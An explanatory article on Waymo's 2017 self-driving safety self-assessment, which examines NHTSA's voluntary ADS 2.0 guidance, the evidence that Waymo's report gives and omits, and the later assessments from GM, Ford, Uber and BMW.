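# Waymo's 2017 safety self-assessment, "On the Road to Fully Self-Driving"

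## The federal guidance that asked for safety self-assessments

In September 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, asked developers of self-driving cars to publish voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs) explaining how they address 12 aspects of safety. Waymo, an American developer, was the first company to respond. It published its 43-page report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, the next month.

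Waymo began in 2009 as a research project inside Google and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. At the time of the report, Waymo's cars drove on public roads with trained test drivers on board. They had covered more than 3.5 million miles, according to Waymo's blog post announcing the report. The company also ran a trial service around Phoenix, Arizona, in which local residents used the cars for daily trips.

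In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no standard covered how well a computer should drive. NHTSA could order a recall once it found a dangerous defect, but it had no power to approve a new technology in advance. It could have started work on a binding rule, but it chose guidance because it was faster, according to NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), the first version of the guidance.

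### The vocabulary of automated driving

NHTSA took its terms from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the machine does. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, and the driver must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a driverless taxi that serves one part of a city, drives without human help under defined conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 vehicle is not limited to such conditions. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. Cruise control with lane-keeping is not an ADS, because the driver still does part of the task.

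A Level 4 system's operational design domain (ODD) consists of the places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which its developer intends it to drive. A company might confine its taxis to the surface streets of one suburb, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night but never in snow. Any statement about the safety of an automated driving system therefore holds only for a particular ODD. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (ADS 2.0), the September 2017 guidance that Waymo answered, lists as an advantage of the concept that a developer can start with an easy domain.

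If snow starts to fall on one of those taxis, or a part fails, the vehicle should move to a minimal risk condition, the reasonably safe state it reaches when it cannot continue its trip. A Level 3 system may do this by handing control to an alert driver. A Level 4 vehicle may have no driver, so it must reach that state on its own, usually by stopping, preferably outside a lane of moving traffic.

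### From a signed letter to a public document

The 2016 policy, which NHTSA issued that September under the Obama administration, asked companies for a "safety assessment letter" on each automated system. The letter would go to the agency's Office of the Chief Counsel and cover 15 areas. For each area, the company would mark whether it met the guidance, did not meet it, or considered the area not applicable, and a company official would sign and date the answer. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a new feature was tested on public roads, and a new letter after any significant update, such as one that let the system drive at higher speeds.

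The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA listed a rule to make it mandatory among its next steps. Its advice to the states was also inconsistent. The agency wrote that states should not write the guidance into law, yet its model policy suggested that applicants for a state testing permit should certify that they followed the guidance, for instance by attaching a copy of the letter. Within days, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had drafted a rule that made such a certification a condition of a permit. CEI and R Street, two free-market think tanks that commented jointly on the guidance, cited the California draft as proof that the policy was confusing the states. They were right on this point, because a state could hardly follow the model policy without giving the guidance some legal force.

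NHTSA replaced the policy with ADS 2.0 on September 12, 2017, under the Trump administration. The agency had received 160 public comments on the earlier version, according to its notice *Automated Driving Systems* (2017). The new text was 27 pages long, down from 112. It also stressed that the guidance was voluntary, describing it with that word in 53 places, compared with none in the 2016 policy, according to CEI's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*.

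The new guidance replaced the letter to the regulator with a document for the public and excluded Level 2 systems. Insurance Journal reported that carmakers praised it, and that some had feared regulators could use the letters to hold the technology back. Safety groups were hostile. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a watchdog group, said the administration had provided "no real guardrails to promote safety over shareholders". Neither version was binding, so less was lost than his criticism suggests, but the new guidance did drop the signed letter in which a named official would have told the regulator where a system fell short.

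NHTSA also reduced the 15 areas to 12 elements. It dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification, and it removed data sharing from the element on data recording. The agency gave its reasons that December in *Reports, Forms, and Record Keeping Requirements* (2017), a notice about the paperwork the guidance would create. It said it had kept the elements that affect vehicle safety, have some consensus behind them and can feasibly be measured.

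In NHTSA's view, privacy did not meet the first of these tests and was in any case the responsibility of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The 2016 policy had asked companies to give owners choices about the collection of their location data and to keep no more personal data than they needed. In *NHTSA Revised Automated Vehicle Policy Lacks Privacy Safeguards, Senate Considers Draft Bill* (2017), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected to the change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *First Take*, readers who wanted NHTSA's current view on privacy had to follow an endnote to a website and click through a long series of questions and answers.

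NHTSA called ethics an essential topic but saw no consensus on what an acceptable decision would be and no metric for judging one. The 2016 policy had raised cases in which a car can protect one person only by endangering another. It had also given the more ordinary example of a car that must cross a double yellow line to pass a parked vehicle. A version of that example remains in ADS 2.0, under traffic law.

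NHTSA dropped data sharing because it had decided to concentrate on the records that investigators need to reconstruct a crash. On its website, the agency also cited companies' worries about giving away proprietary information, a reason that CEI and R Street quoted with approval.

The December notice contains no reason for omitting registration and certification. CEI explained the omission by saying that registration is properly a matter for the states, but despite its name, the element covered tasks that states don't do when they register cars. In 2016 NHTSA had asked companies to tell the agency what automated equipment they produced, and to put a label or display in the vehicle that told drivers what the system could do.

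### The 12 elements

These are the elements that remained, in NHTSA's order:

1. System safety: an engineering process that searches for hazards and provides backups for malfunctions.
2. Operational design domain: where and when the ADS can drive.
3. Object and event detection and response: how the ADS notices and reacts to other road users, and to oddities such as a police officer directing traffic.
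4. Fallback: how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.
5. Validation methods: the use of simulation, test tracks and public roads to test all this.
6. Human machine interface: how the vehicle tells people inside and around it what it is doing, or that something is wrong.
7. Vehicle cybersecurity: protection against hacking, and the reporting of weaknesses to the rest of the industry.
8. Crashworthiness: protection of occupants when another vehicle hits theirs, and safe crash behavior in vehicles that carry nobody.
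9. Post-crash behavior: a return to a safe state, for instance by cutting power to the wheels.
10. Data recording: enough information to reconstruct a crash, including whether the ADS or a human was driving.
11. Consumer education and training: teaching staff, dealers and customers what the system can and cannot do.
12. Federal, state and local laws: how the ADS obeys traffic law and keeps up with changes in it.

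For most of these, NHTSA encouraged companies to have a documented process but left its content to them and set no pass marks. Behavioral competencies, the driving skills that a system should show in its ODD, are a typical case. In 2016 NHTSA printed 28 examples of these skills, including merging at high speed and yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks, adapted from work by California PATH, a research program at the University of California, Berkeley. NHTSA dropped the list from the text of ADS 2.0 but kept a reference to the Berkeley work, with an endnote quoting the researchers' warning that the skills were "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for driving in public. Each developer decided which skills its system needed and how to test them, and could do the testing itself or use an independent body. NHTSA said it took this approach because the technology was changing fast and no single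 standard existed for measuring a company's methods.

### What a self-assessment had to contain

NHTSA defined a VSSA as a public document in which a developer shows how it addresses the 12 elements, either by following the guidance or by using its own methods. The agency wanted a concise summary rather than an exhaustive account of a company's work. It prescribed no format, but the document was to contain no confidential business information because anyone could read it.

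For each element, the company was to acknowledge either that it had "considered" the element during product development or that the element was not applicable. This was a large change from the three lines of the 2016 letter, because a company could no longer state that its system met the guidance or that it did not. A company that had thought about fallback but built a poor one could truthfully write that it had considered fallback.

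Companies did not have to write a VSSA, and NHTSA could not compel them to. They could test and deploy vehicles before publishing one, and the agency did not approve what they wrote. NHTSA also "strongly" encouraged states not to put the guidance into their statutes, arguing that conflicting state and federal rules could impede deployment. This removed the ambiguity that had produced the California draft. If states complied, the guidance would have no legal force at any level of government. NHTSA could still investigate defects and order recalls, but only after a problem had appeared.

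NHTSA gave four purposes for the document. It was to demonstrate to the public, and to states and consumers in particular, that developers were

- considering the safety aspects of their systems;
- communicating and collaborating with the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department;
- encouraging the industry to establish its own safety norms;
- building public trust and confidence through transparent testing and deployment.

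None of the four purposes is to prove that a vehicle reaches some level of safety. A company could serve all of them with a document that contained no crash rates or test results. In *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, a February 2025 filing, NHTSA called VSSAs high-level summaries and confirmed that it neither reviews nor approves them. The agency has at times described them in stronger terms, and wrote in the same filing that they give companies a way to "demonstrate the safety of ADS". Summaries that it does not review give that claim little support. ADS 2.0 was then still NHTSA's latest policy on the subject and was not being revised, and the agency declined to make the assessments compulsory.

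### The template and the October workshop

The agency published a short example, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, to show companies what it had in mind. It covers a single element, crashworthiness, for an imaginary Level 4 vehicle with four seats and two large doors. Its headings outline a summary of crash simulations and physical tests, the benchmarks used in them, protection for children under 12, and measures to reduce injuries to pedestrians. Companies choose their own benchmarks, and no entry requires a score.

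On October 20, 2017, NHTSA held a public workshop on the assessments. Its main purpose was to hear what made it hard for companies to disclose such information, according to the event page, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*. Around the same time, a dispute arose over the assessments' format. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), a transport policy institute, reported that November that NHTSA seemed at first to have imagined a standard form for companies to fill in. Some commenters feared that companies would then write only about the listed topics. The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, told the agency at a later meeting that there should be no standard yet. But without a standard format, NHTSA's staff would have to search each document for the facts they needed, and readers would find it harder to compare companies.

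That later meeting took place on November 6. The transcript, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), records that Heidi King, then the agency's acting head, told the audience that one company had already published an assessment discussing all 12 elements. King did not name the company, but the Eno Center for Transportation identified Waymo's assessment as the first published. Eno thought Waymo had tried to inform both the public and the regulator with one document, and that the result looked more like a research report than a formal submission to an agency.

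## What Waymo's 2017 report says and what evidence it gives

Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* has four main sections on the company's safety program, how the vehicles work, testing, and dealings with the public. Two appendices list driving skills and crash scenarios that Waymo tests. Eight of NHTSA's 12 elements appear by name in the report's headings, and the other four (crashworthiness, human machine interface, consumer education and traffic law) are covered under other headings. Waymo did not follow NHTSA's order or mark each element as considered or not applicable.

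| NHTSA's element | Place in the report | What Waymo describes |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Section 1 | Five areas of safety, hazard analysis |
| Operational design domain | Section 2 | Types of limits, mapped areas |
| Object and event detection and response | Sections 2 and 3, both appendices | Sensors, software, skills tested |
| Fallback | Section 2 | Safe stops, backup systems |
| Validation methods | Section 3, both appendices | Simulation, test track, public roads |
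| Human machine interface | Section 4 | Screens, sounds, buttons, rider support |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | Section 2 | Encryption, isolation of steering and braking from outside communication |
| Crashworthiness | Sections 1 and 3 | Fiat Chrysler's certification of the minivan |
| Post-crash behavior | Section 2 | Automatic alert to Waymo's operations center, repairs |
| Data recording | Section 2 | Analysis of video and sensor data after a collision |
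| Consumer education and training | Section 4 | Briefings for trial riders, a public campaign |
| Federal, state and local laws | Section 2 | Traffic rules built into the software |

The report covers some topics more thoroughly than others. Waymo defines crashworthiness and says that Fiat Chrysler certified the modified Pacifica minivans to federal standards, but it doesn't discuss new seating layouts or using the car's sensors to protect occupants better, both of which NHTSA had encouraged companies to consider. Waymo also doesn't list what its vehicles record, or confirm that the record shows whether the computer or a human was driving.

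### The claim that 94 percent of crashes involve human error

Waymo opens the report by citing the 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year and the rising number of deaths in the United States. It then says that 94% of "these crashes" involve human error, but the source it cites, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), covers only American crashes involving light vehicles. It summarizes a survey of 5,470 such crashes from 2005 to 2007, including nonfatal ones.

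Investigators went to each crash scene and normally assigned one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. NHTSA warned that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not take it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly designed road, investigators may record only the late braking as the critical reason. They also inspected vehicles mostly from the outside, so they could have missed internal faults.

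Waymo's word "involve" is more careful than the wording in the letter that opens ADS 2.0, where Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao called human error the major factor in 94% of all fatal crashes, which the survey did not find. Even with Waymo's wording, the figure does not show how many crashes a self-driving car would prevent. Among the driver-related reasons, 41% were errors of recognition, such as inattention, and 33% were errors of decision, such as misjudging a gap in traffic. A computer doesn't get drunk or sleepy, but it also has to recognize objects and judge gaps, and a survey of human drivers cannot show how often it will fail at either.

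A later edition of the report (Waymo, 2020) leaves the figure out of the introduction and the page of statistics, although the NHTSA paper is still the first endnote. The Transportation Department was still using the figure in January 2022. That month Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, called it misleading and asked the department to drop it, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reports that NHTSA removed the figure from its materials days later.

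### Five areas of safety and the hazard analysis

Waymo calls its approach Safety by Design and divides it into five areas:

- Behavioral safety concerns driving decisions, such as when to yield or change lanes.
- Functional safety means that the vehicle stays safe when a part or a program fails.
- Crash safety is the protection of the people inside during a collision.
- Operational safety covers the passengers' dealings with the car, for instance how they ask it to pull over.
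- Non-collision safety covers other physical harm, such as an electrical hazard to a technician or a firefighter.

A car can do well in one area of safety and badly in another. For example, if every part works but the software misjudges an oncoming truck, the failure is behavioral, and a spare computer may not help.

To find such dangers, Waymo's engineers start by listing hazard scenarios and ways to reduce the risk of each, which may be software requirements, hardware changes or procedures for staff. Waymo names three methods. A preliminary hazard analysis is an early survey of what could go wrong. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of braking, and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts and identifies how each could fail and how that would affect the vehicle.

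The results of the analysis become safety requirements. Engineers design the system to meet them, then test whether the risks have fallen to the levels set in the analysis. Waymo looks for further hazards in test results, national crash data and studies of everyday driving, then repeats the process. Waymo says it built on aspects of MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, and ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

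These are recognized methods, and skipping them would be worrying. But Waymo does not work through any hazard from beginning to end in the report. The glossary defines system safety as the pursuit of "acceptable mishap risk", but the report gives no figure for what Waymo considers acceptable.

### Backups, safe stops and the limits of operation

The report's claims about design are more concrete. A second computer runs all the time and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. A full second braking system takes over if the first fails. The steering has two motor drives with separate controllers and power supplies, and either can steer the vehicle alone. The critical driving systems have independent power sources, and two sets of motion sensors cross-check each other's estimates of the vehicle's position. The vehicle also runs thousands of checks on itself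 every second.

Most of these backups deal with broken parts. Waymo also describes separate collision avoidance systems that scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the vehicle if the main system does not notice or respond to something in its path. An inspector with access to a minivan could check that all this equipment exists, but the report doesn't show how well it works. Waymo gives no failure rates for the parts and no results from tests in which engineers disabled a part to see whether its backup took over.

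Waymo supports its decision to build a Level 4 system with its own 2012 test of a Level 3 system, which drove in a single freeway lane. The drivers trusted the system too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to take control safely. Waymo does not say how many people took part or how it measured their attention. The finding is a good reason to avoid designs that depend on a sudden handover, but it does not show that a car without a driver is safe. It is also relevant to Waymo's road tests in 2017, which relied on people to monitor a car that drove itself. Waymo says it gave its test drivers extensive classroom training and defensive driving courses, but does not say whether this kept them alert.

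NHTSA had asked companies to define their operational design domain (ODD). Waymo names the categories, such as road type and speed range, but gives few details. The vehicles can drive by day and night and in light to moderate rain, should stop safely in a snowstorm, and stay inside an area Waymo has mapped in detail. Waymo does not give a top speed, say whether the domain includes freeways, or draw the boundary of any approved area. A diagram shows terrain, roads and weather with room for future expansion, but its caption reads "For illustrative purposes only." This is a serious gap because readers cannot tell where and when Waymo's safety claims apply.

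### Tests on the track and in simulation

Waymo tests new software first in simulation, then in a few vehicles on a private track, then on public roads. It writes that the vehicles must show on public roads that they can "safely and consistently" travel a set route before the whole fleet gets the update. This is the closest thing to a pass mark in the report, but Waymo does not say how many trips it requires or how many errors it allows.

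Waymo tests the hardware separately. The camera system alone goes through more than a hundred laboratory tests before a vehicle carrying it leaves the garage. Engineers soak, shake and freeze components and corrode them in salty mist to simulate years of wear in weeks. They drove in Death Valley to check the cooling system, taking more than 200 measurements a second.

Waymo assessed driving skills using the 28 behavioral competencies from NHTSA's 2016 policy and added 19 examples of its own, including responding to animals and school buses, crossing railroads, handling faded lane markings and noticing that a door is ajar. Each competency involved many tests. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Waymo staged dozens of situations on its track, including some in which a large truck blocked the car's view and others in which the green light was very short. Engineers then made hundreds of simulated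 variations of each situation.

Waymo also created more than 20,000 scenarios for the simulator at the track, a 91-acre mock city in California that it calls Castle. Some reproduce situations that a car might encounter once in hundreds of thousands of miles. Staff jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets beside the road, lay on skateboards, and threw stacks of paper in front of the sensors.

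Waymo also ran thousands of crash-avoidance tests at the track. It drew them from NHTSA's catalog of 37 pre-crash scenarios, NHTSA's database of fatal crashes and Waymo's own driving. It prioritized rear-end crashes, intersection crashes, lane changes and vehicles running off the road, which together made up 84% of crashes in the NHTSA data it cites. The examples in the second appendix include a wet road with faded markings and another driver running a red light.

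The variety of tests is impressive, but Waymo has not published a pass rate for any competency or crash scenario. The crash tests aim to "avoid or mitigate" a collision, so a car that still hits the vehicle in front, but more slowly, might count as a success.

Waymo acknowledged that no list of scenarios can be complete. Ron Medford, its safety director and a former NHTSA official, told the Washington Post that nobody can program a car for everything it might see, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Waymo is the first company to give a detailed self-driving safety report*. Medford added that a car can pull over safely when it can't determine what to do. This works only if the system detects that it can't.

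### A left turn in Mesa

The report's most detailed example is a left turn at South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona. A flashing yellow arrow there lets drivers turn left when they find a gap in the oncoming traffic. Turning too early endangers the oncoming cars, and waiting too long annoys the drivers behind. Waymo adapted the example from its September 2017 blog post, *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours*. According to the post, Waymo had met few such signals in its hometown of Mountain View, California, but more than 60 intersections in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler had them.

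Waymo describes a four-step process in which engineers first use sensor data to build a virtual copy of the intersection, with the same dimensions, lanes, curbs and traffic lights. The software then drives the turn thousands of times, and engineers repeat these drives after every software update. This taught the vehicles to inch forward at the light and slip in behind the oncoming traffic. Engineers could also try the new skill at every other flashing yellow arrow Waymo's cars had come across.

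In the third step, called fuzzing, engineers change details of the scene, such as the speed of oncoming vehicles and the timing of traffic lights. They also add pedestrians, motorcycles riding between lanes, or joggers zigzagging across the street. In the fourth step, they validate the result on the test track and on real roads, and share the skill with the whole fleet.

Simulation has an advantage over road testing because engineers can hold the traffic fixed and change only the software. On a road, no two left turns are alike, so engineers cannot easily tell whether a better turn came from better software or lighter traffic. The blog post makes this advantage clearer than the report does, because it refers to testing each change in "identical driving conditions", while the report refers to "a variety of driving conditions". Identical conditions are useful for comparing versions of the software,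 and varied conditions are useful for finding where a version fails.

Waymo reports that the vehicle "has learned how to turn confidently". It does not say how many variations the engineers ran, how many of them ended in a collision or near miss, how large a gap it considered safe, or how the simulated traffic behaved. If the oncoming cars always braked for the vehicle, the turn would look safer than it is. Waymo also speaks of "success" before the validation on real roads, and it gives no figures for how well the real turns matched the simulated ones or how often a test driver had to step in.

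### What 3.5 million miles can show

Waymo reported that its vehicles had driven 3.5 million road miles over eight years, in four states and more than 20 cities. In 2016, its software drove 2.5 billion miles in simulation, about 700 times the road total. By the time of the report, as many as 25,000 virtual cars were covering up to 8 million miles a day.

Simulated miles are good for finding faults because engineers can skip what Waymo calls "monotonous highway miles" and concentrate on hard situations. This selection also means that simulated miles cannot yield a crash rate for ordinary driving, which would require a simulator with the same mix of situations as the road and evidence that the two match. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes a later simulator designed for this kind of "statistical realism", down to raindrops on the sensors. The 2017 report gives no measure of how realistic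 its simulations were.

Road miles can yield a crash rate, but 3.5 million of them are far too few to say anything useful about deaths. In 2016, 37,461 people died on US roads, or 1.18 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *USDOT Releases 2016 Fatal Traffic Crash Data* (2017). Waymo printed the number of deaths but not the rate. At that rate, 3.5 million miles would bring about 0.04 deaths:

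3.5 million × 1.18 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.04

An ordinary group of human drivers would therefore very probably have covered the same distance without killing anyone. Suppose Waymo's vehicles also caused no deaths. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. The solution is close to 3 ÷ n:

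3 ÷ 3.5 million ≈ 86 deaths per 100 million miles

That is about 73 times the human rate, and a fleet with that death rate would still have had a one in 20 chance of driving this distance without a death.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock had already done this calculation in the other direction. Using the slightly lower death rate of 2013, they found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

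Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat all the miles as if one unchanging system had driven them. Waymo's miles came from four generations of vehicles and many versions of the software, with test drivers who could prevent a crash by taking over. But a company also has evidence other than mileage. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025 that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that existed beforehand. This argument is fair and gives Waymo's backups and hazard analysis some weight, but how much depends on test results that Waymo did not publish.

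Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same miles could have provided more evidence about them. At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about seven reported crashes and three reported injuries in 3.5 million miles. A comparison based on so few events would be rough, but it could rule out a record much worse than that of human drivers.

### Crashes, disengagements and the decision to remove the driver

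Waymo made no such comparison. The report says that after a collision, the car alerts the operations center and engineers study the data, but it does not give the number of collisions. It mentions crash reporting only in an endnote, where Waymo says it reports crashes as state law requires and cooperates with the police.

Waymo had crash data it could have reported. Kalra and Paddock noted that its fleet, then still part of Google, had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, two involving injuries and none involving a death. They also cited an analysis by Blanco and colleagues, who found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but could draw no conclusion about injuries.

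The report, Waymo's main public document on safety, leaves out the disengagement figures the company had filed with California. A disengagement is when a car leaves automated mode during a test, for example because the driver takes over. Waymo's cars had 341 reportable disengagements in 424,331 miles in 2015 and 124 in 635,868 miles in 2016, according to Automotive Fleet. The rate fell by about three-quarters, to one in roughly 5,100 miles. This is an imperfect measure of safety, partly because it depends on which events a company decides to count, though Dmitri Dolgov, who headed Waymo's self-driving technology, wrote that the company set its thresholds conservatively. Still, a falling rate within one company is some evidence of progress.

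The most important omission is how Waymo would decide that its system was ready for fully self-driving operation on public roads. Waymo wrote that it would first analyze and evaluate the system comprehensively. It did not say what result would be good enough, such as a crash rate, a simulation score or a limit on disengagements, or who in the company would decide. Waymo later published crash counts for driving with nobody at the wheel. When it applied to operate driverless vehicles, it described the safety report as an overview and attached further documents to supplement it.

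## Other developers' self-assessments and the demands for more disclosure

General Motors (GM) published its self-assessment in January 2018, three months after Waymo, and Ford's *A Matter of Trust* followed in August. Like Waymo, both companies were testing Level 4 vehicles for services inside mapped parts of cities. According to a comparison in Traffic Technology Today, none of the three was preparing to sell such cars to individuals. The GM and Ford reports also omitted most of the information missing from Waymo's.

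| | Waymo, October 2017 | GM, January 2018 | Ford, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | Mapped area, day and night, light to moderate rain | Mapped city streets, day and night, light to moderate rain or fog | Mapped city streets at typical urban speeds, day and night, light rain at most |
| Miles driven | 3.5 million | "Millions of miles" of testing, no total | No total |
| Crash results | None | None, though GM was collecting them | None |
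| Pass criteria | No figures | Two thresholds, no figures | Unnamed "milestones" |
| Outside review | Fiat Chrysler certified the minivan | Work with third parties on cybersecurity | Outside assessments of cybersecurity |

GM came closest to explaining what its cars had to achieve, setting two thresholds. First, a car had to operate safely despite any single malfunction, any plausible pair of malfunctions, or one cause that disabled several parts at once. Second, it had to show safe driving in its ODD through "a statistically meaningful experience". To show this, GM was recording miles, crashes and takeovers by test drivers, and it planned to compare the results with those of human drivers in the same environment.

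Matching the environment is important because a low crash rate in the Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo ran its trial service, would be weak evidence about driving in San Francisco. Per 1,000 miles of automated driving, GM's cars dealt with an emergency vehicle 270 times in San Francisco and six times in the Phoenix suburbs, and changed lanes 772 times in the city and 143 times in the suburbs. GM's plan was better than anything in Waymo's report, but it was only a plan, and GM did not say how many miles would be enough, how its cars had to compare with human drivers, or how many crashes they had been in so far.

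Ford published its assessment five months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and it wrote at length about test drivers. Each of its cars carried two people, one watching the road with hands around the wheel and the other watching the system on a laptop. The drivers trained in three phases, which included practice with deliberate faults on a closed course, and faced monthly spot checks. Ford gave more detail about test drivers than Waymo had, but it did not publish the results of the spot checks.

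Ford's self-assessment gave a distance for only one road test, a study of how pedestrians responded to a light bar that signaled what the car was about to do. A human driver disguised as a car seat drove about 2,300 miles in a dense urban area, so that the car appeared to drive itself. Ford did not say how far its actual self-driving test fleet had driven.

### Uber and BMW

Uber stopped its road tests after the Tempe crash. In November 2018 it issued a 70-page report to help win approval to restart them, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*. Uber went further than the others on outside review by commissioning a law firm, LeClairRyan, to examine its safety culture and publishing the firm's recommendations alongside its own report. The reviewers included lawyers who had worked in aviation and accident investigation, according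 to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018).

Uber also acknowledged that it would need measurable evidence that its cars drove more safely than people. It had supported RAND Corporation research that separated leading measures, such as how well a car obeys traffic law, from lagging measures, such as collisions. Leading measures are useful because data on them accumulate faster than data on crashes. But Eno pointed out that Uber cited RAND's examples without developing its own measures.

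Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most detailed criticism. In *Uber ATG Safety Report*, Koopman (2018) called Uber's materials perhaps the most thorough so far but found the system safety section mostly aspirational. Uber's diagram of its software process centered on fixing bugs found in testing and had no steps for requirements, architecture or design. Koopman knew of no field in which bug fixing alone had made life-critical software acceptably safe. Uber depended on its test drivers to prevent crashes in the meantime, so Koopman wanted figures on how often they got distracted. He asked the same of every company testing on public roads.

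Uber said it was working on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman saw nothing in the documents that looked like a formal safety case. Some developers have since moved toward providing one. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, which covers self-driving freight trucks, opens with the company's safety case and has sections on how Aurora decides to release its system and which safety indicators it tracks.

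BMW's July 2020 assessment covered a Level 3 system, which requires a human to be ready to take over. In *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, the Eno Center called it one of the most thorough to date. BMW defined the system's operational design domain fairly clearly as limited-access highways in weather that did not impair the sensors. It addressed all 12 elements and named one "Data Recording and Sharing", restoring a topic that NHTSA had dropped in 2017.

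The longest section of BMW's assessment covered the interface between car and driver, including ways to monitor the driver, but it gave the time allowed for a handover only as "several seconds". At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 570 feet farther in ten seconds than in four. Waymo had given up on Level 3 because of this handover, so the time allowed was probably the figure readers most needed.

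### How many developers published an assessment

Waymo was the only company that had published an assessment in early 2018, when the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog criticized the others for not doing so in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. By September, three companies had published one. Laing (2018) asked other carmakers about their plans in *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports*, a Detroit News article. Honda had no plans to publish an assessment in the near future, and Volkswagen said it was concentrating its tests in Germany. The count rose to 16 by June 2019, according to *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments*, a presentation by NHTSA official Williams (2019), and to 19 by the time of BMW's assessment.

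NHTSA counted 27 assessments from 59 known developers in *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice published in February 2025. The agency compiled the list of developers from its own index, California's permit holders and companies that had reported crashes to it, then removed those no longer operating in the United States. Two of the 27 assessments were only web pages, and four had links that no longer worked. That leaves 21 structured documents that a reader could open, or about one for every three developers.

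NHTSA expected four new assessments a year, each taking about 600 hours and costing about $70,600 in labor. Judging by the cut in total hours, its earlier paperwork estimate had assumed 20 a year.

The agency's records also contain errors, which suggests that it does not keep close track of the assessments. A table in the notice puts one release in 2018 and one in 2019, although Williams had listed 16 companies by the middle of 2019. NHTSA wrote that it knew of no company that had updated its full assessment. But Waymo had issued a new edition in 2020, and Ford had announced *A Matter of Trust 2.0* and said it had shared the document with the Department of Transportation.

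In August 2026, NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, linked to 26 companies and named nine more whose dead links NHTSA had removed. The nine include Uber and Argo AI, which developed Ford's driving system. Tesla and BMW are in neither list, although Tesla held a permit to test in California in 2018 and BMW's assessment was once on NHTSA's website. The index is a poor archive, since a reader who relied on it would miss two of the five documents compared here.

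### "Marketing brochures" and the call for binding rules

John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety assessment, but credited the company for publishing something. After GM and Ford had published their own assessments, Simpson said none of the three showed which tests the cars had passed. He also argued that a working voluntary program would have produced 55 assessments, one for each company with a California test permit.

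The complaint about tests is correct, but "brochure" is too harsh a word for the engineering content. Waymo's account of its backup systems and GM's thresholds for malfunctions gave outsiders specific claims to question. The companies had also delivered roughly what NHTSA requested.

Consumer Watchdog wanted enforceable federal rules. It noted that much of what the public knew about the technology came from California, which required developers to report any crash within ten days and disengagements once a year. Heidi King, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, replied in 2018 that a voluntary approach was appropriate because "a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated". This reasoning is partly circular, since the missing test and crash results could have shown whether there was a need.

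The administration also argued that it had no power to require the assessments. That is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's 2016 plan to make its safety letter mandatory by rule and its 2021 order requiring companies to report certain crashes.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer, health and law enforcement groups and insurers, made a similar complaint in October 2018. It said companies could release "glossy marketing brochures" instead of information the public could use to judge a system's safety, Streetsblog USA reported. King answered that the government would use its power to order recalls if vehicles proved unsafe, but the coalition wanted protection before a defect appeared.

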